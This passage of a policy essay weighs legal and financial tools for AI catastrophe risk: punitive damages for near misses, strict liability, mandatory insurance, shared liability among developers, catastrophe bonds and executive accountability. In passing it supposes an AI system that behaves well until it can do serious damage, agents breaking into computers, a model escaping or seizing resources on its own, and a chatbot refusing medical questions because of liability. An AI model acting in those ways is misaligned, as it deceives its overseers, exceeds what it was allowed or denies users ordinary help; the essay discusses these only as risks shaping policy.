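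If M were $10 million and F were 3, damages for the clinical trial with three warning signs would be $540 million. With all eight signs, damages for the same injuries would be about $131 billion. Hanson's damages are much easier to calculate than Weil's, because a jury would only have to count the signs instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But they follow the actual risk less closely, because somebody has to choose M and F and every warning sign counts equally.

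### Catastrophes without warnings

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare. In the $500 billion case, a developer with a 5% chance of a near miss would expect to pay for only an eighth of the risk. He sees no strong reason to think near misses will be rare. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents broke into computers and did limited damage, which supports his view for that kind of incident.

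Other dangers may come with less warning. Terrorists who use a chatbot to design a virus might fail without anyone noticing, or they might kill millions. An AI system that understood its situation might also behave well until it could do serious damage. The system in Weil's clinical trial example revealed itself early, which he suggests might be because it had narrow goals or understood too little. Later systems may not reveal themselves so early.

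Developers could also reduce the number of small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones. Weil's weighting makes this less profitable, but only if the court can tell which precautions would have reduced both risks. He admits that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, in which case he would want other policies.

A developer might also hide near misses. Settling quietly with victims who know what happened saves it little, because each clinical trial victim could demand close to $20 million to drop the case. The developer saves far more if the victims never learn that an AI system was involved. Ramakrishnan worries that any liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, which society depends on them to do.

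Strict liability removes one reason for developers to stay ignorant of risks, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness with internal documents. The punitive damages Weil proposes could restore that reason, since an engineer's memo estimating a 1% chance of catastrophe would be very useful to victims in court. Weil answers that juries should ask what the developer ought to have thought, so ignorance would not be a complete defense. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators, but he doubts that this would fully solve the problem.

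A huge award could even make a developer more reckless afterwards. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin may gamble to save itself. If the $500 billion developer paid $400 billion, its shareholders would have only $100 billion left to lose. Without the prospect of further punitive damages, they would accept a 50% risk of catastrophe for a project that added $100 billion, compared with 17% before.

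### Guessing at events that did not happen

To calculate punitive damages, a jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur. In the interview, Weil imagined a system that had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, the award would be $81 billion, with $80 billion of it coming from the extinction risk. If another expert put the chance of extinction at one in 100 million, the award would fall to $1.8 billion.

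Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, even if nobody states them. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a particular system failed. He adds that individual juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their mistakes are not systematically biased.

His first point seems right, but random mistakes do matter when awards approach the value of the company. Suppose the correct award is $400 billion and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $700 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $500 billion can pay only $500 billion of the larger one, so it pays $300 billion on average. Such mistakes weaken deterrence even if juries are as likely to award too much as too little.

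### The Constitution and malice

American law normally allows punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. Weil says that state courts and legislatures both have the power to drop this requirement. He thinks the requirement makes little sense if the damages are meant to deter, because careful people can also impose risks they don't pay for.

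The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because legislatures can't override it. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the ordinary damages. At a ratio of nine to one, a $400 billion punitive award would require about $44 billion of harm, which most people would call a catastrophe rather than a near miss.

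Some precedent supports larger ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million of punitive damages for $19,000 of harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's award would be for a risk to such people, so developers would have a strong argument on appeal. A legislature might try to collect the money as a government charge instead, though the Constitution's ban on excessive fines could limit that too.

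### Harms taxed, benefits unpaid

Strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause others but doesn't compensate them for the benefits they provide. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for a technology with so many uses. A medical chatbot might save many lives and still suggest a reasonable but wrong diagnosis to a patient who then dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death might make the chatbot refuse to answer medical questions.

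The same problem can arise with near misses. Suppose the $500 billion developer's success would bring the public $150 billion of benefits that the company can't charge for. The project would then be worth about $48 billion to society on average, but a $400 billion award for near misses would still lead shareholders to cancel it.

Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. In this example, a prize of about $105 billion for success would be enough. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change particular decisions. If answering a medical question earns a developer $1 and exposes it to $5 of expected liability, the developer will refuse to answer, however large its annual grant. Only a payment for each useful answer would help, and a government would struggle to calculate millions of such payments.

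His objection is strongest for everyday harms, where developers make many small decisions and users get most of the benefit. It is weaker for the few large decisions that could cause a catastrophe, such as whether to release a new model, because a government could more easily attach a prize or subsidy to them. This is a reason to limit strict liability to catastrophic dangers, as the Future of Life Institute does, but also to extend it to near misses, which its bill omits.

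### At the center or in a supporting role

Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues called tort law important but "subsidiary" in May 2024. It already applies to AI developers, adapts to new technology case by case and is harder for an industry to capture than a single agency is. But they doubted that it could deal with harms larger than a company's assets, damage to elections, or victims who never learn that an AI system was involved. Lawsuits can take years, and a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will not fear them. If van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

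Weil replied in August that liability should be at the center of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps. Regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and nobody knows which precautions would make very capable AI safe. Developers are more likely to find out, and strict liability would give them a reason to look. He accepts that judges would create the new rules too slowly, so he wants legislatures to announce them in advance. He would require insurance to deal with developers that underestimate the danger.

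Weil also accepts that liability has limits. American courts can't easily reach foreign developers, and private companies may be unable to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then hurried and caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay. For that reason, he thinks direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

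The disagreement is partly about when someone has to understand the danger. A regulator must understand it well enough to write rules before an accident, while a jury can wait until after one. But waiting is useful only if the first accident is small. In the $500 billion case, near-miss damages cover the whole risk only if a near miss happens at least 40% of the time. Few people would be confident of that for an engineered pandemic, so the case for making regulation central is stronger there. Weil's argument is stronger for badly behaved AI agents, which have already caused several small accidents.

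Ramakrishnan has changed his emphasis. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he calls regulation before harm occurs "urgently required", mainly because liability discourages developers from investigating their own systems. Weil was still presenting his proposal in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

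## Mandatory insurance, shared liability and catastrophe bonds

Mandatory catastrophe insurance would make developers start paying before the first accident, whereas punitive damages for near misses cost them nothing until something has gone wrong. Developers that took bigger risks would pay higher premiums. Limited liability lets shareholders ignore any harm beyond what their company is worth, but an insurer that covers some of that harm would pass the expected cost back to the developer through the premium.

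The premium also reflects the insurer's opinion of the risk rather than the founder's, so even a founder who is sure his system is safe would have to pay it.

### Insuring the $500 billion developer

Suppose the $500 billion developer has to buy $1 trillion of cover, which pays victims once the company's own assets have run out. Its project has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. A fair premium, equal to the average payout, would therefore be $10 billion. This reduces shareholders' expected gain from $94 billion to $84 billion, so they still go ahead. The premium would cancel their gain only if the cover reached about $9.4 trillion.

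The insurance industry could not sell that much coverage. Brokers put the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at roughly $700 billion to $800 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of what is needed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, but they also need that money for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. One company can buy roughly $20 billion of coverage. A fair premium for that would be $200 million, and after paying it, shareholders would be $93.8 billion ahead.

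Smaller amounts of cover could still make the developer more careful. The $10 billion precaution that would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% was worth only $5.4 billion to the developer's shareholders. With $1 trillion of cover, the precaution would also reduce the premium from $10 billion to $1 billion, which would make it worth $14.4 billion to them. They would then pay for it, and the project would become good for society. Cover of about $510 billion would be just enough to make the precaution worth its price to them. With $20 billion of cover, it would save them only another $180 million, and they would still refuse.

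Compulsory insurance can therefore improve safety with far less cover than it would need to stop a bad project. But even $510 billion is about 25 times what the market offers, and the calculation assumes that the insurer can tell that the precaution works.

### No liability, no premium

A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes, so if a developer owes victims nothing, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge for the danger. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) comments on a report that experts were preparing for California. Weil and Arnold object to the report's suggestion that encouraging insurance could by itself make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

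Requiring developers to buy insurance doesn't solve this problem. If victims of the $20 trillion catastrophe had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, although the project would be just as dangerous. Weil and Arnold mention several things that could have this effect, including gaps in existing law, federal rules that override state law, and victims who don't sue. A liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would reduce the premium almost to zero for any developer that met its conditions.

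Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. A government can tax carbon dioxide as companies emit it, but they think a tax on AI risk would be impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. An insurer faces a similar difficulty because it must set a premium before any harm occurs, and they accept that this limits what insurance can do. An insurer has an advantage over a tax official because it loses its own money if it sets the price too low.

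### When insurance makes people careless

Insurance can also create moral hazard. Suppose the $500 billion developer faces a 2% chance of a $10 billion accident and could halve that chance with a $60 million precaution. Without insurance, the precaution would be worth buying because it would cut the company's expected loss by $100 million. If an insurer covered the whole loss and charged the same premium with or without the precaution, the developer would save nothing by taking it.

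The insurer can restore the incentive either by making the developer pay more than $6 billion of the loss itself, or by inspecting the developer and charging $100 million less if the precaution is in place. It may be better not to insure accidents that a rich developer could pay for anyway. Weil would start the cover only after a developer has exhausted its own assets, so the developer's money would stay at risk and the insurer's would pay for losses beyond it.

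Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and research showing that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and that American towns still base their building rules on its model codes.

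People disagree most about cyber insurance, which is probably the closest comparison to AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that insurers' questionnaires and discounts raised security standards across industry. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. According to CSIS's summary of their study, insurers competed on price, checked customers' security only superficially, and may have helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches. That would be especially harmful in AI, where outsiders already know little about what goes wrong inside companies.

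A questionnaire shows what an insurer asked for, but not whether its customers became safer. The oil industry in Texas offers a better test.

### Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. A small producer could instead go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened after Texas made this harder.

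Producers with good records could once pay a small fee instead of posting a bond. A law passed in 2001 began to require a bond or similar security from nearly all producers, usually between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells they operated. Most producers would get the bond from a surety company, which pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. The surety company therefore wants to know whether a producer is likely to fail, and it can charge risky producers more or turn them away.

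About 6% of producers soon left the market. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records, and larger companies took over most of their wells. The small producers that remained cut their oil output by about 5%, but the largest producers did not. Small producers also abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer water-protection rules. The large producers are a useful comparison because they could already pay for their cleanups, so the bond changed little for them.

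The bond gave producers an incentive to be careful, and it also removed careless producers before they abandoned more wells. A one-time catastrophe calls for the same kind of screening in advance.

But surety companies in Texas had a much easier job than an AI insurer would, because the state has hundreds of thousands of wells and it is well known roughly what plugging one costs. A similar bonding rule for AI would probably work best on small companies like Character.AI. It would do less about the richest developers, and might even help them by driving out smaller competitors.

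### How America insures nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a better comparison for the size of the harm. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers had made clear that they would not cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could pay, as CSIS describes it. Congress has kept renewing the law, most recently until 2065. For a large plant, the money for victims comes from these sources:

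| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The start | The plant's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| The next part | The owners of every large American reactor, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically | Congress has promised to consider further compensation |

The owners owe their share in yearly installments of at most about $25 million per reactor, so collecting all of it would take more than six years.

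A nuclear operator's coverage pays for an accident no matter who was to blame. Victims can sue the maker of a faulty valve, and the same coverage pays the claim. This saves suppliers from each buying insurance against the same meltdown, but it also gives the valve maker less reason to make a better valve. After a serious release of radiation, operators waive most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

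Nobody in the industry has to pay more than the two layers provide. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, several times the American limit. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears losses above it and the plants pay no premium for this protection. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. The Congressional Budget Office valued it in 2008 at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of new nuclear power. The economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes had earlier estimated about $2.3 million. These estimates differ by more than a factor of three despite decades of experience running reactors, so an estimate for AI would be much less certain.

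It is also unclear how much the insurance has improved safety. The insurers' own engineers inspect plants, but Three Mile Island was insured when its reactor partly melted down in 1979. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. The industry also founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Plants must join INPO to buy the mutual's cover, and bad inspection results can raise their premiums. INPO once told a plant owner's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the company's chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored, which led to both executives' dismissal.

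*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers this safety system unusually effective. The companies created it because they realized that one bad operator could turn the public against all of them, and because they knew the regulator could take away their licenses. Insurance later strengthened the system.

### Trout's plan for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying much of the nuclear scheme to AI. The AI scheme would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a fixed limit, whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to carry insurance.

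Trout wants a limit because unlimited cover would be unaffordable or impossible to buy. Making one party liable saves legal costs and lets insurers commit all their capacity to that party. Because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to rely on, he expects they would have to work out how one might happen and inspect developers regularly. They would also have reasons to pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because a safer industry would cost them less.

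The liability limit has become harder to choose since 2024. Trout says it should be well above what the developer could pay, or it would protect the developer's own assets. He also suggests that a limit far above, say, $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. For the developer with $500 billion in assets, a $200 billion limit would protect $300 billion and raise shareholders' expected gain from $94 billion to about $97 billion. Insurers could not come close to covering a limit above the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, so the nuclear formula no longer fits the richest developers.

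Making developers do less might also be the right result, as it would be for the $500 billion developer if it skipped the precaution.

In December 2025, Trout published *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and might gain from a law requiring it. Trout says that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. His main conditions can be compared with the state of the industry:

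| Insurance is more likely to reduce harm if... | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| something else makes companies too careless | Yes. They race one another, and many founders are overconfident |
| the customers are large companies that are worth inspecting | Yes |
| losses could be so large that the insurer can't wait to learn from claims | Yes, for catastrophes |
| liability is clear and strict | No. Most victims would have to prove negligence, and there are few precedents |
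| the insurer specializes in the risk, ideally as a mutual | No such insurer covers catastrophes |
| insurers can at least name the ways things could go wrong | Partly |

Insurance would therefore be useful in this industry, but most of the conditions it needs to work are missing. Trout thinks a law would have to create them. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, from one specialized insurer that covers the main developers. He thinks ordinary product accidents can be left to the market because customers already punish companies for them.

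A single insurer covering every AI developer would have a good reason to fund safety research, because it would benefit whichever company used the results. Individual developers fund too little of this research because their rivals can copy the results. If the insurer were a mutual, each developer would also own part of it and have a say in how it treats the others.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have few members, all facing similar risks. A car insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing this year, but five AI developers might discover the same flaw in the same month. The members could also use the insurer to keep out new competitors, and its directors would come from the companies whose optimism it is supposed to correct. A regulator could appoint independent directors, but it would then need some of the expertise that insurance was supposed to supply.

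Trout expects insurers to cope reasonably well with dangers they can name but can't measure precisely, and badly with dangers nobody has thought of. A flaw that appears only in a more capable model could easily be one of these unforeseen dangers. He doubts that any other institution would do better.

### Making rivals pay

Developers could instead insure each other. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, charging the surviving insurers for its unpaid claims.

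A court would first find one developer liable, and that developer would pay until it had nothing left. The other companies would then divide the remaining bill according to how risky each one was, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman also considers asking the others to pay before the liable developer runs out of money, in case it has people or research that would help prevent the next disaster. That developer might then have to repay them over time.

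Suppose the $500 billion developer has four rivals, together worth $3 trillion. If its project caused the $20 trillion catastrophe, victims could claim up to $3.5 trillion instead of $500 billion. The developer's own shareholders would still expect to gain $94 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. But the rivals would expect to lose $30 billion on a project that earns them nothing, so they would have a strong reason to interfere.

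A developer's rivals could, for example, help pay for its precautions. The $10 billion precaution was worth only $5.4 billion to the developer, but it would be worth another $27 billion to its rivals, so they could contribute the missing $4.6 billion and still gain $22.4 billion. Friedman likewise hopes that developers would share safety tools, agree on audits and set up mutual insurers. He would protect such agreements from competition law.

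The proposal is much weaker as a way to stop a dangerous project altogether. If the five companies made the decision together and shared the profits, they would expect to gain $64 billion and would go ahead. The proposal would also add less than $3 trillion to their exposure if a catastrophe would ruin their share prices anyway. And after a disaster that frightened investors away from AI, the companies might be unable to raise much of what they owed.

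A formula that divides the bill according to computing power, model size or revenue charges companies by size. A large careful developer could owe more than a small reckless one, and a developer that improved its safety without shrinking would save nothing. Friedman wants safer companies to pay less, but the formula would then have to include inspections or test results, which are harder to measure and easier to manipulate.

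The nuclear industry gives some reason to doubt that rivals would monitor each other. Since 1975, American reactor owners have had to help pay for one another's accidents, yet they set up INPO to monitor plant safety only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out this delay and notes that the owners pay only after an accident. Four years may have been too short a test, and the payments they could owe were smaller then. But AI developers might find it even harder to monitor each other, because they keep their most advanced work secret. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could make monitoring easier.

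Moral hazard could return if a reckless developer expected others to pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the developer would have to lose everything before others paid. He adds that rivals who suspect a company of becoming reckless at their expense have more reason to watch it. At present the public bears the same loss and has almost no way to monitor developers.

### Catastrophe bonds

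Insurers sell some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that AI developers could do the same.

A developer would create a separate company to sell a catastrophe bond. Investors might buy $100 million of it, and the company would keep their money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe of a specified kind occurred, some or all of the $100 million would pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended.

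Catastrophe bonds have an advantage over lawsuits because the money is set aside before a disaster. Victims could be compensated even if the developer and its insurer both became insolvent.

The hard part of designing a catastrophe bond for AI is deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but could take years. It could pay out faster if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources by itself, but it might then fail to pay after a real disaster or pay after a harmless event. Or it could pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain total. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but each company would have less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which a technical failure would put the money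 into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it.

Investors want far more than the average loss in return for taking a risk they don't understand. AI Frontiers assumes an average loss of 2% a year, and adds four to six times that amount to compensate them, so the annual coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

One proposal for AI catastrophe bonds assumes that five large developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million a year would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, and the market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

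To encourage safety, the coupon would depend on an independent score of each developer's precautions, with safer developers paying less. But a developer paying $10 million a year would get only $70 million to $100 million of cover. Halving its coupon by becoming safer would save it $5 million a year, a small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The score might matter more than the saving, because customers, employees and regulators would see it.

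A larger bond would have more effect, partly because it would be very expensive. For the $500 billion developer with its 1% risk, the same markup would raise the annual cost of $1 trillion of cover from $10 billion to between $50 billion and $70 billion. Cover of about $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion would then cancel the shareholders' gain. However, investors would charge this markup because they were uncertain, and it would discourage good projects as well as bad ones. The whole catastrophe bond market is also far smaller than $1 trillion.

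Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually cause a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably reduce the value of AI catastrophe bonds and technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger might be greater than developers or regulators assumed. A lack of buyers would be some evidence of that, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 10% one.

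### A shrinking market

Insurers are excluding AI from the policies they already sell. By April 2026, state officials had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage, according to The Information, as cited by CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurance groups have filed for such exclusions. One exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, would apply to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

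Some insurers have obtained permission to exclude AI from coverage but haven't done so yet. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use such an exclusion.

Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one enormous claim. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms may use the same model, so a single flaw could hurt them all. Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable.

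The leading AI developers can carry on without insurance unless the law requires them to have it. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover in 2025, and this limit did not stop it from building more powerful models. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's cover, from its own funds. CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI deployment in America, since many companies won't do what they can't insure. This may be true of a hospital choosing whether to use a chatbot, but it isn't true of the leading developers.

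Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some other risks. A captive can set money aside for claims, but unless it buys reinsurance, it gives the developer no outside opinion of the danger and adds little to what victims could collect. Trout would therefore not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

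New companies sell AI insurance, but with low coverage limits. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC's customers must pass tests of their AI agents every quarter, which is the kind of supervision that supporters of insurance hope for. In July 2026, AIUC published a report with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It claimed that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in old policies whose premiums didn't account for that risk. This may well be right, but AIUC sells separate AI policies, so it benefits if insurers and their customers believe it.

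CSIS also has an interest in the debate, because it wants governments to license independent organizations to verify that AI systems are safe. The nonprofit Fathom developed that idea and sponsored the study. In May 2026, two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Their argument is more convincing for faulty chatbots than for catastrophes, since cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and neither it nor AI insurance has had to pay for a loss in the trillions.

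Insurers could price AI risk better if they knew about more accidents. CSIS recommends a national database modeled on the one for American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year to that system because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. That protection would be hard to combine with punitive damages for near misses, which make it very expensive for a developer to admit to one. A country might have to choose which incidents companies can report without penalty and which they must pay for.

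### The government as insurer

CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI disasters that private insurers can't absorb. The AIUC report sketches a version based on the nuclear scheme. Private cover would pay the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS would wait until insurers have better data before putting the backstop into effect.

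The nuclear model may not transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, one agency supervises them, and the location of an accident is clear. A flaw in an AI model could do damage in thousands of places, and lawyers might argue for years over whether it was one catastrophe or many. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which events qualify and who decides.

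A free backstop would also repeat the problem with the nuclear cap. A $30 billion industry fund would cover 0.15% of a $20 trillion loss, and the developer would pay nothing for the government's promise to deal with the rest. The AIUC report itself warns that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard.

The government could charge for its promise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions a possible premium for disasters too large for private insurers, including those that would leave nobody alive to make a claim. The premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend it on safety. For the $500 billion developer, the harm beyond its own assets is $19.5 trillion, so a 1% risk would cost $195 billion. Shareholders would then expect to lose $101 billion, the same as society, and would cancel the project even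 if the government did not have $19.5 trillion to pay out.

But the decision would depend heavily on someone's estimate of the risk. If officials put it at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the charge would be only $19.5 billion and the project would go ahead, as it would with any estimate below about 0.48%. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical for this reason. Private insurers could help by publishing how they price smaller AI disasters, but they would first have to start insuring them.

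## Personal accountability for executives

The company pays the premiums, damages and fines, so the executive who chose to take the risk loses money only through his shares. If a court fined the $500 billion developer $1 billion, a hired chief executive with $100 million of shares would lose about $200,000. If he had already sold his shares and left, he would lose nothing.

A penalty can also fall on the wrong people. In September 2016 the bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, most of them in junior jobs, but John Stumpf was still chief executive.

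### Why executives seldom pay

Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and for the company's benefit. They won't overrule a decision just because it turned out badly. In 2009 a Delaware court relied largely on this rule to dismiss nearly all of a suit by Citigroup shareholders who blamed the bank's directors, including Robert Rubin, for its subprime losses.

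An exculpation clause in a company's charter goes further, because it removes liability even for carelessness that a shareholder can prove. Delaware began to allow these clauses in 1986, a year after its Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale in a two-hour meeting. In 2022 it let the clauses protect senior officers too, except when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. The clauses don't cover disloyalty or deliberate wrongdoing.

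Companies also indemnify executives, promising to pay their legal costs, and often the damages, if they acted in good faith. Where the company can't pay, directors' and officers' insurance usually does. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (those who don't work for the company) of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

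Most of these protections concern suits by shareholders. A bystander can sue an executive who personally took part in a wrong, but that is hard to show in a large company. Florida is trying something similar on the public's behalf. Its suit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Dickinson Wright, which expects other states to draft their own versions. Even if Florida won money from Altman, OpenAI or an insurer might reimburse him, so a penalty only reaches the executive who made the decision if nobody else can pay it.

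### Pay that can disappear

A company that defers a bonus promises it now and pays it years later, so it can cancel the bonus if trouble appears before then. A clawback recovers money the executive already has. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company doesn't have to sue an executive who may have spent the money. British regulators used to make banks defer part of their most senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years, but shortened the period in 2025.

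Wells Fargo's board canceled or recovered $69 million of Stumpf's pay, but only after the scandal had become public. Any clawback that depends on the board's discretion has this weakness.

Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to claw back bonuses that they awarded on the basis of accounts they later corrected. They must do so even if the executive did nothing wrong, and they may not reimburse the executive. The rule covers only accounting errors, so a model that escaped and did billions of dollars of damage wouldn't by itself trigger a clawback. A developer could add its own trigger, such as a release that broke its published safety policy. The clause would also have to cover the proceeds of share sales, because founders make their fortunes from shares rather than bonuses.

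Another idea is to pay executives partly in debt. The company promises an executive a fixed sum in, say, ten years, which makes the executive one of its creditors. The sum doesn't grow if the company doubles in value, but the executive may lose all of it if the company fails. UBS has paid part of its senior bankers' bonuses this way for more than a decade, using notes that it cancels if its capital falls too low. Credit Suisse staff held similar awards, which became worthless when the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's rescue in 2023.

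Holding company debt does little to deter an executive from risking ruin if he also has a large shareholding. In the earlier example, a project with a 1% chance of ruining the $500 billion developer would otherwise raise its value by a fifth. An executive with $100 million of shares would expect to gain $18.8 million from it. Adding a $100 million note would reduce his expected gain by only $1 million, and only a note of nearly $1.9 billion would cancel it. So the notes would have to replace most of his shares. But an executive paid entirely in notes would have a financial reason to refuse any risk of ruin, however much good the project might do. The notes also give him no more reason to prevent a $20 trillion catastrophe than a $500 billion one, because either would bankrupt the company.

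### Signatures and named managers

After the Enron fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a public company to certify its accounts. An executive who willfully certifies false accounts can face up to 20 years in prison. Certification makes it harder for executives to deny responsibility for the accounts, but prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew they were false. The first chief executive to stand trial under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. All five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

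Before each release, an AI developer's chief executive could certify that the company had carried out every test in its safety plan. An auditor could check whether the tests took place and what they found. The executive couldn't honestly certify that the model was safe, because nobody knows how to establish that.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes a named person responsible for each important risk in a bank. The bank files a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and the regulator must approve the appointment. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it can show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally voted to put the burden of proof on managers, but reversed this in May 2016.

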